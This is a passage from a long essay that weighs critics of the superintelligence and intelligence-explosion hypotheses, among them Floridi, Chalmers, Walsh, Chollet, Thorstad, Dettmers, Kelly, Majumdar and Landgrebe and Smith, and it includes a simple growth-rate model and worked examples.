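Floridi's positive theory is that AI is a new form of agency, meaning successful action, that needs no intelligence. In 2022 he wrote that agency had "irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence" for the first time in history. A satellite navigation system, for example, finds the fastest way home without knowing what a home is. In *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), the Spanish edition of a book he published in Italian in 2025, he hopes people will come to use "AI" as they use "horsepower", without taking the term literally.

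Floridi explains the success of such machines partly by what he calls enveloping. A car manufacturer builds a factory around its robots, where every part arrives in the expected place at the expected moment. He argues that we have been doing the same on a much larger scale by filling the world with sensors, data and connected devices. In his view, machines outperform us because we have adapted the environment to them, not because they deal with it intelligently.

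The theory answers Searle well, because it allows machines to outperform people without having minds. But it also removes AItheism's main objection to superintelligence. Good's argument applies equally to a machine that understands nothing but designs machines better than people can. The argument requires only that agency without intelligence can beat us at designing machines, and Floridi expects machines to perform some tasks that are beyond our abilities.

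Floridi even describes a small case of improvement without intelligence. He compares AlphaZero, which improved by playing against itself, to two knives that sharpen each other. More generally, he says that digital technologies improve by analysing their own output and using it as input. AlphaZero improved only at games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and designing machines is a much less well defined task. But that difference between the tasks has nothing to do with whether the machine understands them.

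Enveloping gives Floridi a possible answer. If machines succeed only where people have arranged the environment for them, they may fail at any task whose environment we can't arrange. This would be a serious obstacle for a robot nurse or diplomat, but less of one for a machine that writes programs, because its whole environment is already digital, including the code, the tools for running it, and many of the tests that show whether it works. Programming is therefore among the easiest skills to envelop, and it is also the most useful one for making better software.

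Floridi says that if opponents define thinking as doing things better by processing more data, the dispute becomes "a linguistic debate". He is right, but whichever word we choose, we still have to ask how far agency without intelligence can go, and his argument that Turing machines lack minds doesn't settle that.

### The aubergine bet

In 2015, Floridi offered to bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018, exactly five years after Schmidt's remark. If one did, he would eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates. He invited Schmidt, Gates, Hawking and Musk to take the bet with a food they disliked.

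Floridi had judged the competition himself and thought it a safe bet. In the 2015 contest, a judge said that a car could not fit into a parking space "because it was too small", and asked what was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied: "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know." Floridi saw this as a trick from the 1960s, when programs such as ELIZA kept a conversation going by repeating people's words back to them. He also blamed the judges, who sometimes asked questions like "Do you like ice cream?" and could learn nothing from either answer.

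The deadline passed without a winner, and Floridi didn't have to eat the aubergine. The bet was even safer than he suggested, because the organisers reserved the gold medal for a program that could also handle images and sound. The contest has since lapsed, so nobody can win the medal now.

Programs have since passed a test like the one Turing described. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment once with undergraduates and once with an online panel. They told some of the programs to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

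With these instructions, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the actual human. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, got 56%, which was not significantly different from an even split. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 got 36%. An older model, GPT-4o, got 21% without a persona, and ELIZA got 23%.

ELIZA's score supports Floridi's complaint about interrogators, since almost a quarter of them chose a program from the 1960s over a person. But careless interrogators who guessed at random would have chosen GPT-4.5 about half the time, not 73% of the time. The persona's effect also suggests that the test measures how well a program imitates a particular kind of person, as well as what it can do. Five minutes is also a short time to find a program's weak points.

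However, Turing himself used the five-minute figure. He predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so a machine would need to fool people only 30% of the time. Floridi set a harder test in the Financial Times, requiring the judge to fail to tell the difference 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 with its persona did well enough to pass either test.

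Floridi doesn't have to conclude that GPT-4.5 is intelligent. In 2022, he compared the Turing test to a driving test, where failing shows that someone is not a safe driver but passing doesn't prove that they are. But he can no longer cite every program's failure as evidence against true AI. He had called the test a very low bar, used it to check whether AI was getting any closer, and reported that all programs kept failing it in the same way. His case now rests more heavily on the claim that Turing machines have no mental life.

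### Floridi since ChatGPT

ChatGPT did not change Floridi's mind. In his essay *La IA como agencia sin inteligencia* (Letras Libres, 2023), he treated it as another case of agency without intelligence and asked what people would need to know to use it. He no longer wanted students to summarise the *Divine Comedy* without ChatGPT, but to learn to ask it for a summary in the right way, check the answer and know what to correct. In *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence* (Vilaça and Karasinski, 2024), an interview about Singularitarianism and the rise of generative AI, he again stressed that language models don't really reason.

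Floridi still compares his opponents to believers. In the Scienza in rete interview *L'intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano*, he says that some people "believe" in AI and that their visions of it are too abstract to refute. He also calls AI an active tool with wide scope to operate on its own.

In *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi adds an account of why talk of superintelligence persists. He argues that AI is a financial bubble, with inflated valuations and too little regulation, and compares it to five earlier ones, including the dot-com and cryptocurrency booms. In his view, the bubble and science fiction stories about ultraintelligence reinforce each other, and both stem from a habit of describing machines as if they were minds and minds as if they were computers.

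Much of this may be true, but investors could be overpaying for AI companies whether or not superintelligence is possible. The internet kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, even though many internet companies collapsed.

Floridi also conjectures in the book that generative AI is inherently fallible, which he links to a trade-off between certainty and scope. If he is right, a system that can attempt almost any task will sometimes make mistakes. That would rule out an infallible machine, but Good's definition requires only that a machine far surpass people, who also make mistakes.

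In September 2026, Floridi told Perfil (*Luciano Floridi*) that we should not try to slow AI down, but should bring it into our lives intelligently and critically. Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026) reported in November that he considers some fear of such a powerful tool healthy, and that his real worries are data, the effect on the environment, and who controls what. In an El País interview the same month, published in Portuguese by Instituto Humanitas Unisinos as *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), he describes the theory of an AI apocalypse as the sum of disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed.

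Floridi has long distrusted the motives of people who make claims about AI. In 2015 he wrote that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with financial reasons to say that it is. This is sensible advice, but a financial motive doesn't show that a prediction is false, and not everyone who makes one has such a motive. Good had no AI company to promote when he described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

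In the preface to *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi comes closer to setting a limit on machines when he writes that the sky of our own intelligence is the limit of artificial agency. If he means that machines can do only what people are clever enough to set up, the limit may be very high, because people can set up machines that learn or design other machines. If he instead means that machines can't get beyond what people could think of themselves, AlphaZero had already gone beyond that at Go in 2017.

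## Doubts about runaway growth and about a single scale of intelligence, 2010 to 2026

Floridi's account leaves open how capable machines could become by designing other machines. Several critics have addressed that question without relying on any claim about minds. Some accept that machines may surpass people but deny that each improvement would make the next one easier. Others doubt that "more intelligent than people" has a clear meaning.

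### The obstacles Chalmers listed

In 2010, Chalmers listed objections to his own argument. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

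He describes structural obstacles that would stop this. People might already be close to the highest intelligence possible. Higher levels might exist but be out of reach, because we aren't clever enough to build anything cleverer than ourselves. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but points out that small differences in ability can greatly affect what people design. His example is Turing, who designed the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example is a little misleading, because Turing could draw on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers, and we can't tell how much of the difference was due to his brain.

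Designers might also get stuck, just as a walker in fog who always goes uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain a few miles away. Chalmers replies that intelligent systems can vary in so many ways that there is usually another way to improve them. Designers can also "leap" to a quite different design if it looks promising.

Even if one ability compounds, the abilities we care about may not grow with it. A machine might keep getting better at programming and remain very bad at settling border disputes. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Part of his answer is that the machine doesn't need to settle disputes itself if it can build another machine that does. Weak chess players, for example, have written programs that play very well.

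He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a choice by people, or by the machines themselves, not to continue.

### Walsh's fast-thinking dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gave six arguments against runaway growth. He is not an AItheist, since he predicted that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away. But he thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

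One of his arguments is that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that a machine might also improve the quality of its thinking by representing problems in better ways. The dog is a good reply to anyone who relies on speed alone, but the example concerns an ability the dog never had. An engineer can already design machines, and one who worked a thousand times faster would do a year's work in about nine hours.

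Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the point at which runaway growth begins. Like Floridi, he cites Copernicus and Darwin, and he thinks AI will show that our intelligence isn't special either. Defenders of the singularity might reply that we are special because we can design intelligent machines. Walsh says they would then be assuming that we can design one good enough to start the process, which is what they have to prove.

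He is right that nobody has proved it. But the argument depends on machines becoming good enough at AI research to speed it up, not on human intelligence being special. Chalmers allows that in principle this could happen while machines were still well below us in other ways.

Walsh also distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it, and he regards this as one of his strongest arguments. By 2016, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had greatly improved speech recognition, but this did not make the networks any better at improving deep learning, which researchers still had to do themselves. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn.

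This is true of a speech recogniser, but some systems do programming or AI research, and for them doing the task well means improving the methods. Engineers can also copy a program, change the copy and keep whichever version works better. People can't do this with their brains, so the comparison with people is less discouraging than it looks.

Walsh's remaining arguments concern diminishing returns, limits on intelligence, and problems that would take any computer too long to solve. He accepts that we have no reason to think we are near the limit of intelligence, but sees little reason to think the limit is far above us. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy reviewed all six arguments and largely agreed with them, since he had made similar ones a year before Walsh. He still thought a singularity was more likely than Walsh did.

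### Chollet on brains and civilisations

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to the idea of a machine that redesigns itself. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that most human intelligence is in language, books, tools and institutions rather than in our brains, and that a gifted person who grew up without them would achieve very little. No individual has ever designed something more intelligent than a human being. In his view, if anyone does, it will be the work of a whole civilisation over many generations, so we shouldn't expect one machine slightly cleverer than a person to do it alone.

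Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered that human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, but only people have civilisations, so a difference in brains can matter enormously even if surroundings matter too. A machine could also build on our civilisation by reading our books and using our tools, and its owners could run thousands of copies that worked together.

Chollet's second argument drew on systems that already improve themselves, such as science. Science produces instruments and computers that make further research easier, and far more people work in it than a century ago. Yet he argued that its progress has been fairly steady rather than explosive, because each discovery is harder to make than the last.

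This is better evidence than a thought experiment about a lone machine. But the scientists of 2017 had much the same brains as those of 1917, so the record doesn't include the step Good cared about, in which the researchers become more capable.

### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad made the case against runaway growth in more detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which the journal Philosophical Studies later published. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that it rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions", and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given enough evidence for them.

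One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied Moore's law and found that the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. A machine that took over this research would therefore have to keep getting better at it just to maintain the same pace.

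Another reason is that a process with many stages can't go much faster than its slowest stage allows. If a laboratory spends one month designing an experiment and eleven months running it, a machine that designs experiments instantly saves only one of the twelve months.

Thorstad also notes that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance. For example, as computers became exponentially faster, the ratings of chess programs rose by roughly the same number of points each year.

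These are good reasons to reject the claim that an explosion is inevitable, and they put the burden of proof on the people who predict one. But transistor counts kept doubling for decades because the number of researchers grew about as fast as the difficulty of the work. Companies could add machine researchers faster than they can train people, because they could copy one as soon as they had enough computers to run the copy. Whether growth speeds up depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

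### A model of growth

We can describe much of this disagreement with one equation:

dI/dt = c × I<sup>p</sup>

I is the level of machine ability, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the initial pace, and p describes how much the pace depends on the level already reached. If p = 2, a machine twice as able makes progress four times as fast. If p = 1, it makes progress twice as fast, and if p = 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast. If p is negative, every improvement makes further progress slower in absolute terms, because the difficulty of the problems grows faster than the machine's ability.

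Suppose that I = 1 at the start and c = 0.1 a year, so that ability is rising at 10% a year to begin with. The solutions are:

- for p = 2, I = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite when t = 10;
- for p = 1, I = e<sup>0.1t</sup>, which is ordinary exponential growth;
- for p = 0.5, I = (1 + 0.05t)<sup>2</sup>;
- for p = −1, I = √(1 + 0.2t).

| p | Level after 10 years | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
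|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | infinite | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.3 years | 43 years | 180 years |
| −1 | 1.7 | 15 years | 495 years | about 50,000 years |

These cases would be hard to tell apart for the first few years. After ten years, exponential growth has reached 2.7 and growth with p = 0.5 has reached 2.25, a difference that measurements of something as vague as intelligence could easily miss.

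The table also shows that diminishing returns delay machines from passing a given level but don't prevent it. With p = 0.5 there is no explosion, and yearly percentage growth falls steadily, but the machine still reaches every level eventually. The same is true with p = −1, though for most purposes a delay of 50,000 years is the same as never. To prove that machines can never pass a given level, a critic has to show that there is a ceiling at or below it.

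In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds twice the starting level (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2). In Chalmers's example, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. But intelligence can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last. If the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any number, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 10 times the starting level.

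So a critic has to show that the gains shrink fast enough to create a ceiling. Even then, the ceiling could be above human intelligence. If a machine began at human level and stopped at twice that level, its growth would not be runaway, but it would still be more intelligent than any human. Walsh accepts this outcome, so his argument does little to support AItheism.

The case of p = 2 has a different problem. As in Chalmers's example of computer speed, growth becomes infinite only because each doubling takes half as long as the one before (5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, focuses on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if this interval rapidly approaches zero. The paper concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent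 economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

Training a large model or manufacturing a new chip takes time, so a limit of this kind is very plausible, but it may not be very reassuring. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. With p = 2, the limit has no effect until the machine reaches 64 times its original level, and after that the level still doubles every month.

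### Dettmers on physical limits

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers tries to supply the missing upper limit. He works on making AI run efficiently, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people who discuss superintelligence treat it as a philosophical thought experiment. He blames this habit on Oxford philosophy and the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area. In his view, they miss the basic fact that "computation is physical".

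A chip has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory close to those circuits is fast, but there isn't room for much of it, and larger stores are further away and slower. If a chip can do 1,000 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one number, and a program uses each number 100 times, the arithmetic circuits will be idle 90% of the time, and doubling their speed will hardly help. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

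Dettmers argues that the graphics chips that run most AI stopped making large gains in performance for their price around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once or twice. For example, a chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 can move twice as many numbers at a time, and one that uses 4 bits can move twice as many again, but manufacturers can't keep halving the bits forever. He also thinks that steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources, and he expected only a year or two more of useful growth from larger systems. A superintelligence would face the same constraints, so he doesn't believe it could improve itself without limit.

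Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's team writing low-level software for AI chips, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have. Training uses only about 20% of a chip's capacity, and he believes that designing software and hardware together could improve performance about tenfold. Using the same chips perfectly would improve it at most fivefold, so the rest would have to come from newer chips or larger systems. Dettmers and Fu later discussed their disagreement on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

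Fu's reply concerns how soon the limit will arrive. Two commenters on Dettmers's essay raised a more basic difficulty. Dirk Bruere pointed out that the essay ignores analogue devices such as memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. Jeff Brower noted that a human brain runs on about 40 watts (most estimates are nearer 20), while leading AI systems need megawatts.

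This comparison shows that AI hardware is very inefficient, but also that physics allows human-level intelligence on less power than a light bulb uses. Dettmers gives reasons to expect that today's kind of chip will run out of room for improvement. His title makes a much broader claim, and to support it he would have to show that nobody will find a better kind of hardware.

### AI research by machines in 2026

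When Walsh wrote in 2016, only people improved deep learning, but AI now does some of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figures warrant caution.

Even if the figures are right, the share of work that machines lead does not measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose the 26% had taken up 26% of everyone's time, and Claude now does it instantly. If the other 74% takes as long as before, research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For research to go ten times as fast, machines would have to remove 90% of the time it takes. Thorstad's point about the slowest stage therefore matters a good deal here, because training runs and experiments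 take time whoever designs them.

In the same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was. On his reading, results on OpenAI's tests with real research tasks had been flat. That is evidence against an explosion already being under way, but flat results on one set of tasks are weak evidence about what later systems will do.

Neither piece of evidence gives a value for p. To estimate it, researchers would need to measure how the pace of progress changes as the machines get better, separately from the effect of spending more on chips and staff. A few months of figures from one company aren't enough for that. But the evidence does show that the feedback Good imagined has begun in a weak form, so critics can no longer say that AI plays no part in improving AI.

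### Kelly's many dimensions

The growth model measures intelligence on a single scale, like height. Walsh points out that the choice of scale matters. If p = 1, ability grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so growth looks steady on a logarithmic scale. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove the explosion when p = 2, because the logarithm also becomes infinite in year 10. But for less extreme growth, whether intelligence is "exploding" depends on the scale, and nobody has agreed on one.

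A critic who heard one of Chalmers's talks objected, in an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The version of Chalmers's argument that relies on programming ability avoids this difficulty.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, calls superhuman AI "a kind of myth" in a 2017 essay on his site The Technium. He says the most common mistake is to think of intelligence as a single dimension, and criticises Bostrom for drawing it as a line along which intelligence increases. Kelly thinks there are many kinds of thinking, and that each animal or machine has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than people. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

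Kelly is surely right that being better at one thing doesn't make a squirrel more intelligent overall, and different people might weigh its abilities differently. But he needs the stronger claim that no machine could be ahead of us however the abilities were weighed.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, seem to support the stronger claim. They state that all learning or search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

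A small example shows why. Suppose each day is either sunny (S) or rainy (R), and two forecasters see the weather for two days and must predict the third. One always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and the other always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences: SSS, SSR, SRS, SRR, RSS, RSR, RRS and RRR. The first forecaster is right about SSS, SRR, RSS and RRR, and the second is right about the other four. Any other forecaster would also be right about four of the eight, because the same first two days are followed by sun in one sequence and rain in another.

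Now suppose the weather comes in spells and changes at most once in three days. This rules out SRS and RSR, so the first forecaster is right in four of the six remaining cases, and the second in only two.

The no free lunch theorem depends on giving every possible problem the same weight, including those with no pattern. Learning works in our world because it has plenty of patterns. If the theorem meant that no machine could be more intelligent than a person, it would also mean that no person could be more intelligent than a worm, or do better than random guessing. It does rule out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but Good's definition only requires a machine that beats people at human intellectual activities.

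### AGI relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) builds a more general argument on the same idea. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including competence across many tasks, the ability to learn new ones, and confidence that matches the agent's actual success. An agent can meet these conditions only relative to a collection of tasks, the frequency of each task, a scoring method, and a limit on computing power and other resources.

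Majumdar then proves that whether a system counts as an AGI can change with the distribution of tasks. An agent that does well at one task and badly at another meets the standard if only the first task comes up, but fails if only the second does. He concludes that it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without specifying the tasks.

We can accept this without doubting superintelligence any more. How well someone drives also depends on the roads, but some people drive better than others on every road in the country. Majumdar calls unqualified claims about AGI undefined, not false, and a machine may pass once someone specifies the tasks.

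Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile. Suppose an AGI may fail on at most 5% of its tasks, and a particular agent fails on 1%. If we replace 6% of its tasks with ones it can't do, it fails on about 7% and is no longer an AGI. Majumdar adds that an arbitrarily small change would be enough, but his proof doesn't show this, because it requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If we replace only 3% of the tasks, the agent fails on at most 4% and is still an AGI.

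Majumdar argues that no program can reliably determine, for every agent, whether that agent is an AGI, and that plans for self-improvement that rely on a machine certifying itself as an AGI are therefore "ill-posed". This doesn't prevent a machine from improving itself by other means. No program can determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have written better and better sorting programs by proving what they can about each one and testing the rest.

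### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist and that people are highly specialised. In his view, we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no free lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent, but he thought that brains, like the largest AI models, could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone play it as well as Magnus Carlsen.

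LeCun answered with a calculation based on the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> different patterns to the brain. A visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cat in view, assigns "yes" or "no" to each pattern, so the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. A complete description of a brain's connections might take 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. On that estimate, there are at most 2 raised to the power 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> different brains, which can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible tasks.

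The calculation is sound, but almost all of those tasks assign "yes" and "no" without any pattern, and nobody would want to do them. The calculation also applies to every machine we could build. If it shows that people are specialised, it leaves more room for a machine to surpass us, since something else might improve on a specialised ability. LeCun doesn't use it to argue for a limit on machines, and he expects them to surpass people eventually. He described the disagreement as largely one of vocabulary, because he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level".

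### Supersized machines

On 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Ben Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, offered seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. The paper is a parody. It doesn't name its targets, but they aren't hard to recognise:

| Argument about size | Similar argument about intelligence |
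|---|---|
| We don't fully understand how bodies grow, so we can't build anything larger than a person. | We understand very little about the brain, so we can't build a mind. |
| "Human-level largeness" could refer to height, weight or volume, so it means nothing. | "Smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions. |
| People can already be any size, because they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders. | People can already solve any problem, because they can use tools and work together. |
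| We evolved to fear large creatures, so the fear is irrational. | Belief in superintelligence comes from psychology or religion, so it is false. |
| A person and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone. | A person working with an AI will always be more capable than the AI alone. |
| No machine can be "larger than life". | No machine can truly understand or be conscious. |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule out large machines. | Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule out machines that think as we do. |

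A parody of this kind tests the form of an argument. We know that cranes are larger than people, so if an argument would prove otherwise from premises that are as true of size as of intelligence, its reasoning must be flawed. The second argument fails this test. Size has many measures, and a lamp post is taller than a person but much narrower. But a large crane is taller, wider and heavier than any person, so we can call it larger without choosing a measure.

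The parody is fair to Bishop's claim that a person will always add something, and even rather generous. Adding a person to a crane always increases the total size, while adding a person to a machine that makes better decisions may make its decisions worse. Both arguments also compare the machine and person together with the machine alone, when the relevant comparison is between the machine and the person. A crane is larger than its driver, even though the two together are larger than the crane alone.

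"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" is less fair to Penrose. In the seventh argument, Garfinkel and colleagues present irrelevant equations and then assert that the conclusion follows. Penrose's argument, by contrast, has definite steps, and his critics had to find the one that fails.

Size and intelligence also differ in a way that supports Kelly's argument. A crane can easily exceed us in height, width and weight at once, because there are only a few such dimensions and they tend to increase together. There are thousands of intellectual tasks, and getting better at one may use resources that a machine needs for another, so it may be much harder to build a machine that is ahead of us at everything. The parody shows that having many dimensions isn't enough to make such a machine impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one. It also doesn't address Walsh's and Thorstad's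 arguments, because none of its seven arguments is about how fast machines will grow.

In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues explain why they claim that large machines are impossible rather than just unlikely to arrive soon. Many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that the machines are unlikely to arrive soon, but think it is worth preparing for distant or improbable events, as people do when they wear seatbelts.

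### Better at everything without a single scale

The example of the crane works for intelligence too. Suppose we score a person and two machines on three tasks:

| | Proving theorems | Diagnosing illness | Negotiating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Machine A | 90 | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| Machine B | 99 | 95 | 40 | 78 |

Machine A beats the person at every task, so it has the higher general competence by Majumdar's measure, which is an average of the scores weighted by how often each task comes up. A's average is higher whatever weights we choose. We can reach this conclusion without numerical scores, as long as we know who did better at each task.

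Machine B beats the person if the three tasks count equally. But if negotiating counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the person scores 77 and B only 51. Kelly's objection applies to ranking B against the person, and also to ranking A against B, since B is better than A at proving theorems and worse at negotiating.

Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, so it describes a machine like A. The definition would still be clear if the table included every task that people value and the best person's score for each. Meeting it would be very difficult, and a machine might spend a long time looking like B, far ahead of us in some columns and behind in others. During that time people could reasonably disagree about whether it was smarter than we are, but they could still find out whether it designed better computer chips than we do by comparing the chips.

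## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled: Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 to 2026

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, try to prove that machines must always fall short of people. Walsh, Thorstad and Kelly raised doubts about runaway growth and about the phrase "smarter than humans", but didn't attempt such a proof. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, that nobody can model human intelligence well enough, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They think the brain obeys physical laws, and they don't appeal to a soul or to anything else outside physics, but they think we can't use those laws to build a working model of the brain.

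### Conversation as the test

An early version of the argument concerned conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned as follows:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the way people behave in conversation.
2. So there can be no computer program that runs such a model.
3. A machine that can't converse as people do is not an AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

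They chose conversation because almost any useful work depends on understanding language. A robot that only carries goods still has to react to a warning, and a program that processes insurance claims has to understand what people have written. They also distrusted definitions of intelligence that don't refer to people. Two AGI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, had defined it as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith replied that this would make a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons intelligent, because it manages to reproduce in a compost heap. This is a fair objection to that definition, but it doesn't affect Good's, which requires a machine to surpass people at intellectual activities but doesn't require it to work as they do.

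A pause in conversation shows why step 1 might be true. Someone may fall silent because the conversation is over, because they want the other person to speak, or because they are in a battle of wills. A listener might tell which from the way the speaker fiddles with a small object, but only with a lifetime's experience of people. Landgrebe and Smith listed three obstacles to training a machine to do this: no known type of mathematical model fits conversation, conversations vary so much that nobody could collect enough examples, and people leave much of what they mean unsaid.

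They then reviewed the methods available in 2019. Differential equations, which relate quantities to their rates of change, describe how heat spreads from a source, but they work only for a small number of variables. The random-process models that analysts use for share prices assume that each change is independent of the past, whereas a remark usually depends on earlier remarks. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a score, had produced superhuman play at Go, but Landgrebe and Smith thought that a conversation has no score to maximise because nobody wins it.

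Developers have since found ways around some of these difficulties. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the examples. To score conversation, developers asked people which of two replies they preferred and trained a second network to predict their choices. They then trained the language model to produce replies that the second network rated highly.

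Searle supposed that his Chinese Room gave perfect answers. Landgrebe and Smith denied that a computer could produce such answers, so tests can be evidence against their claim but not against Searle's. They called the obstacles to a machine that could converse convincingly "insurmountable". Yet in Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 with its persona passed for human in most of its five-minute conversations. Landgrebe and Smith required an AGI to be able to talk about anything for as long as people like, and five minutes of chat falls well short of that. But the result does show that a machine can converse convincingly for a while without the kind of model they thought it needed.

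Landgrebe and Smith kept their position after the new chatbots appeared. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they argued that a language model captures only which symbols tend to occur together, and that its output has no meaning until a person interprets it. They added that models do worse on questions unlike their training data, and may then invent journal articles or Swiss valleys. The point about meaning repeats Searle's argument and has little bearing on performance. The inventions are evidence about performance, but only that of the models that produced them.

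### The argument of the book

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument from conversation to human intelligence as a whole. The book came out only a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*, her introduction to a symposium about it. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. An AGI must have intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
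2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that lets us predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour we can capture in explicit equations. A car engine is complicated, but in this sense it isn't complex. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, picks out seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

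- They evolve, gaining and losing elements and changing how these interact.
- Their elements have different roles, as different molecules do in a cell, and the roles can change.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in them at once.
- They are non-ergodic, which roughly means that we can't predict one run of the system from an average.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
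- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start may become large ones later.

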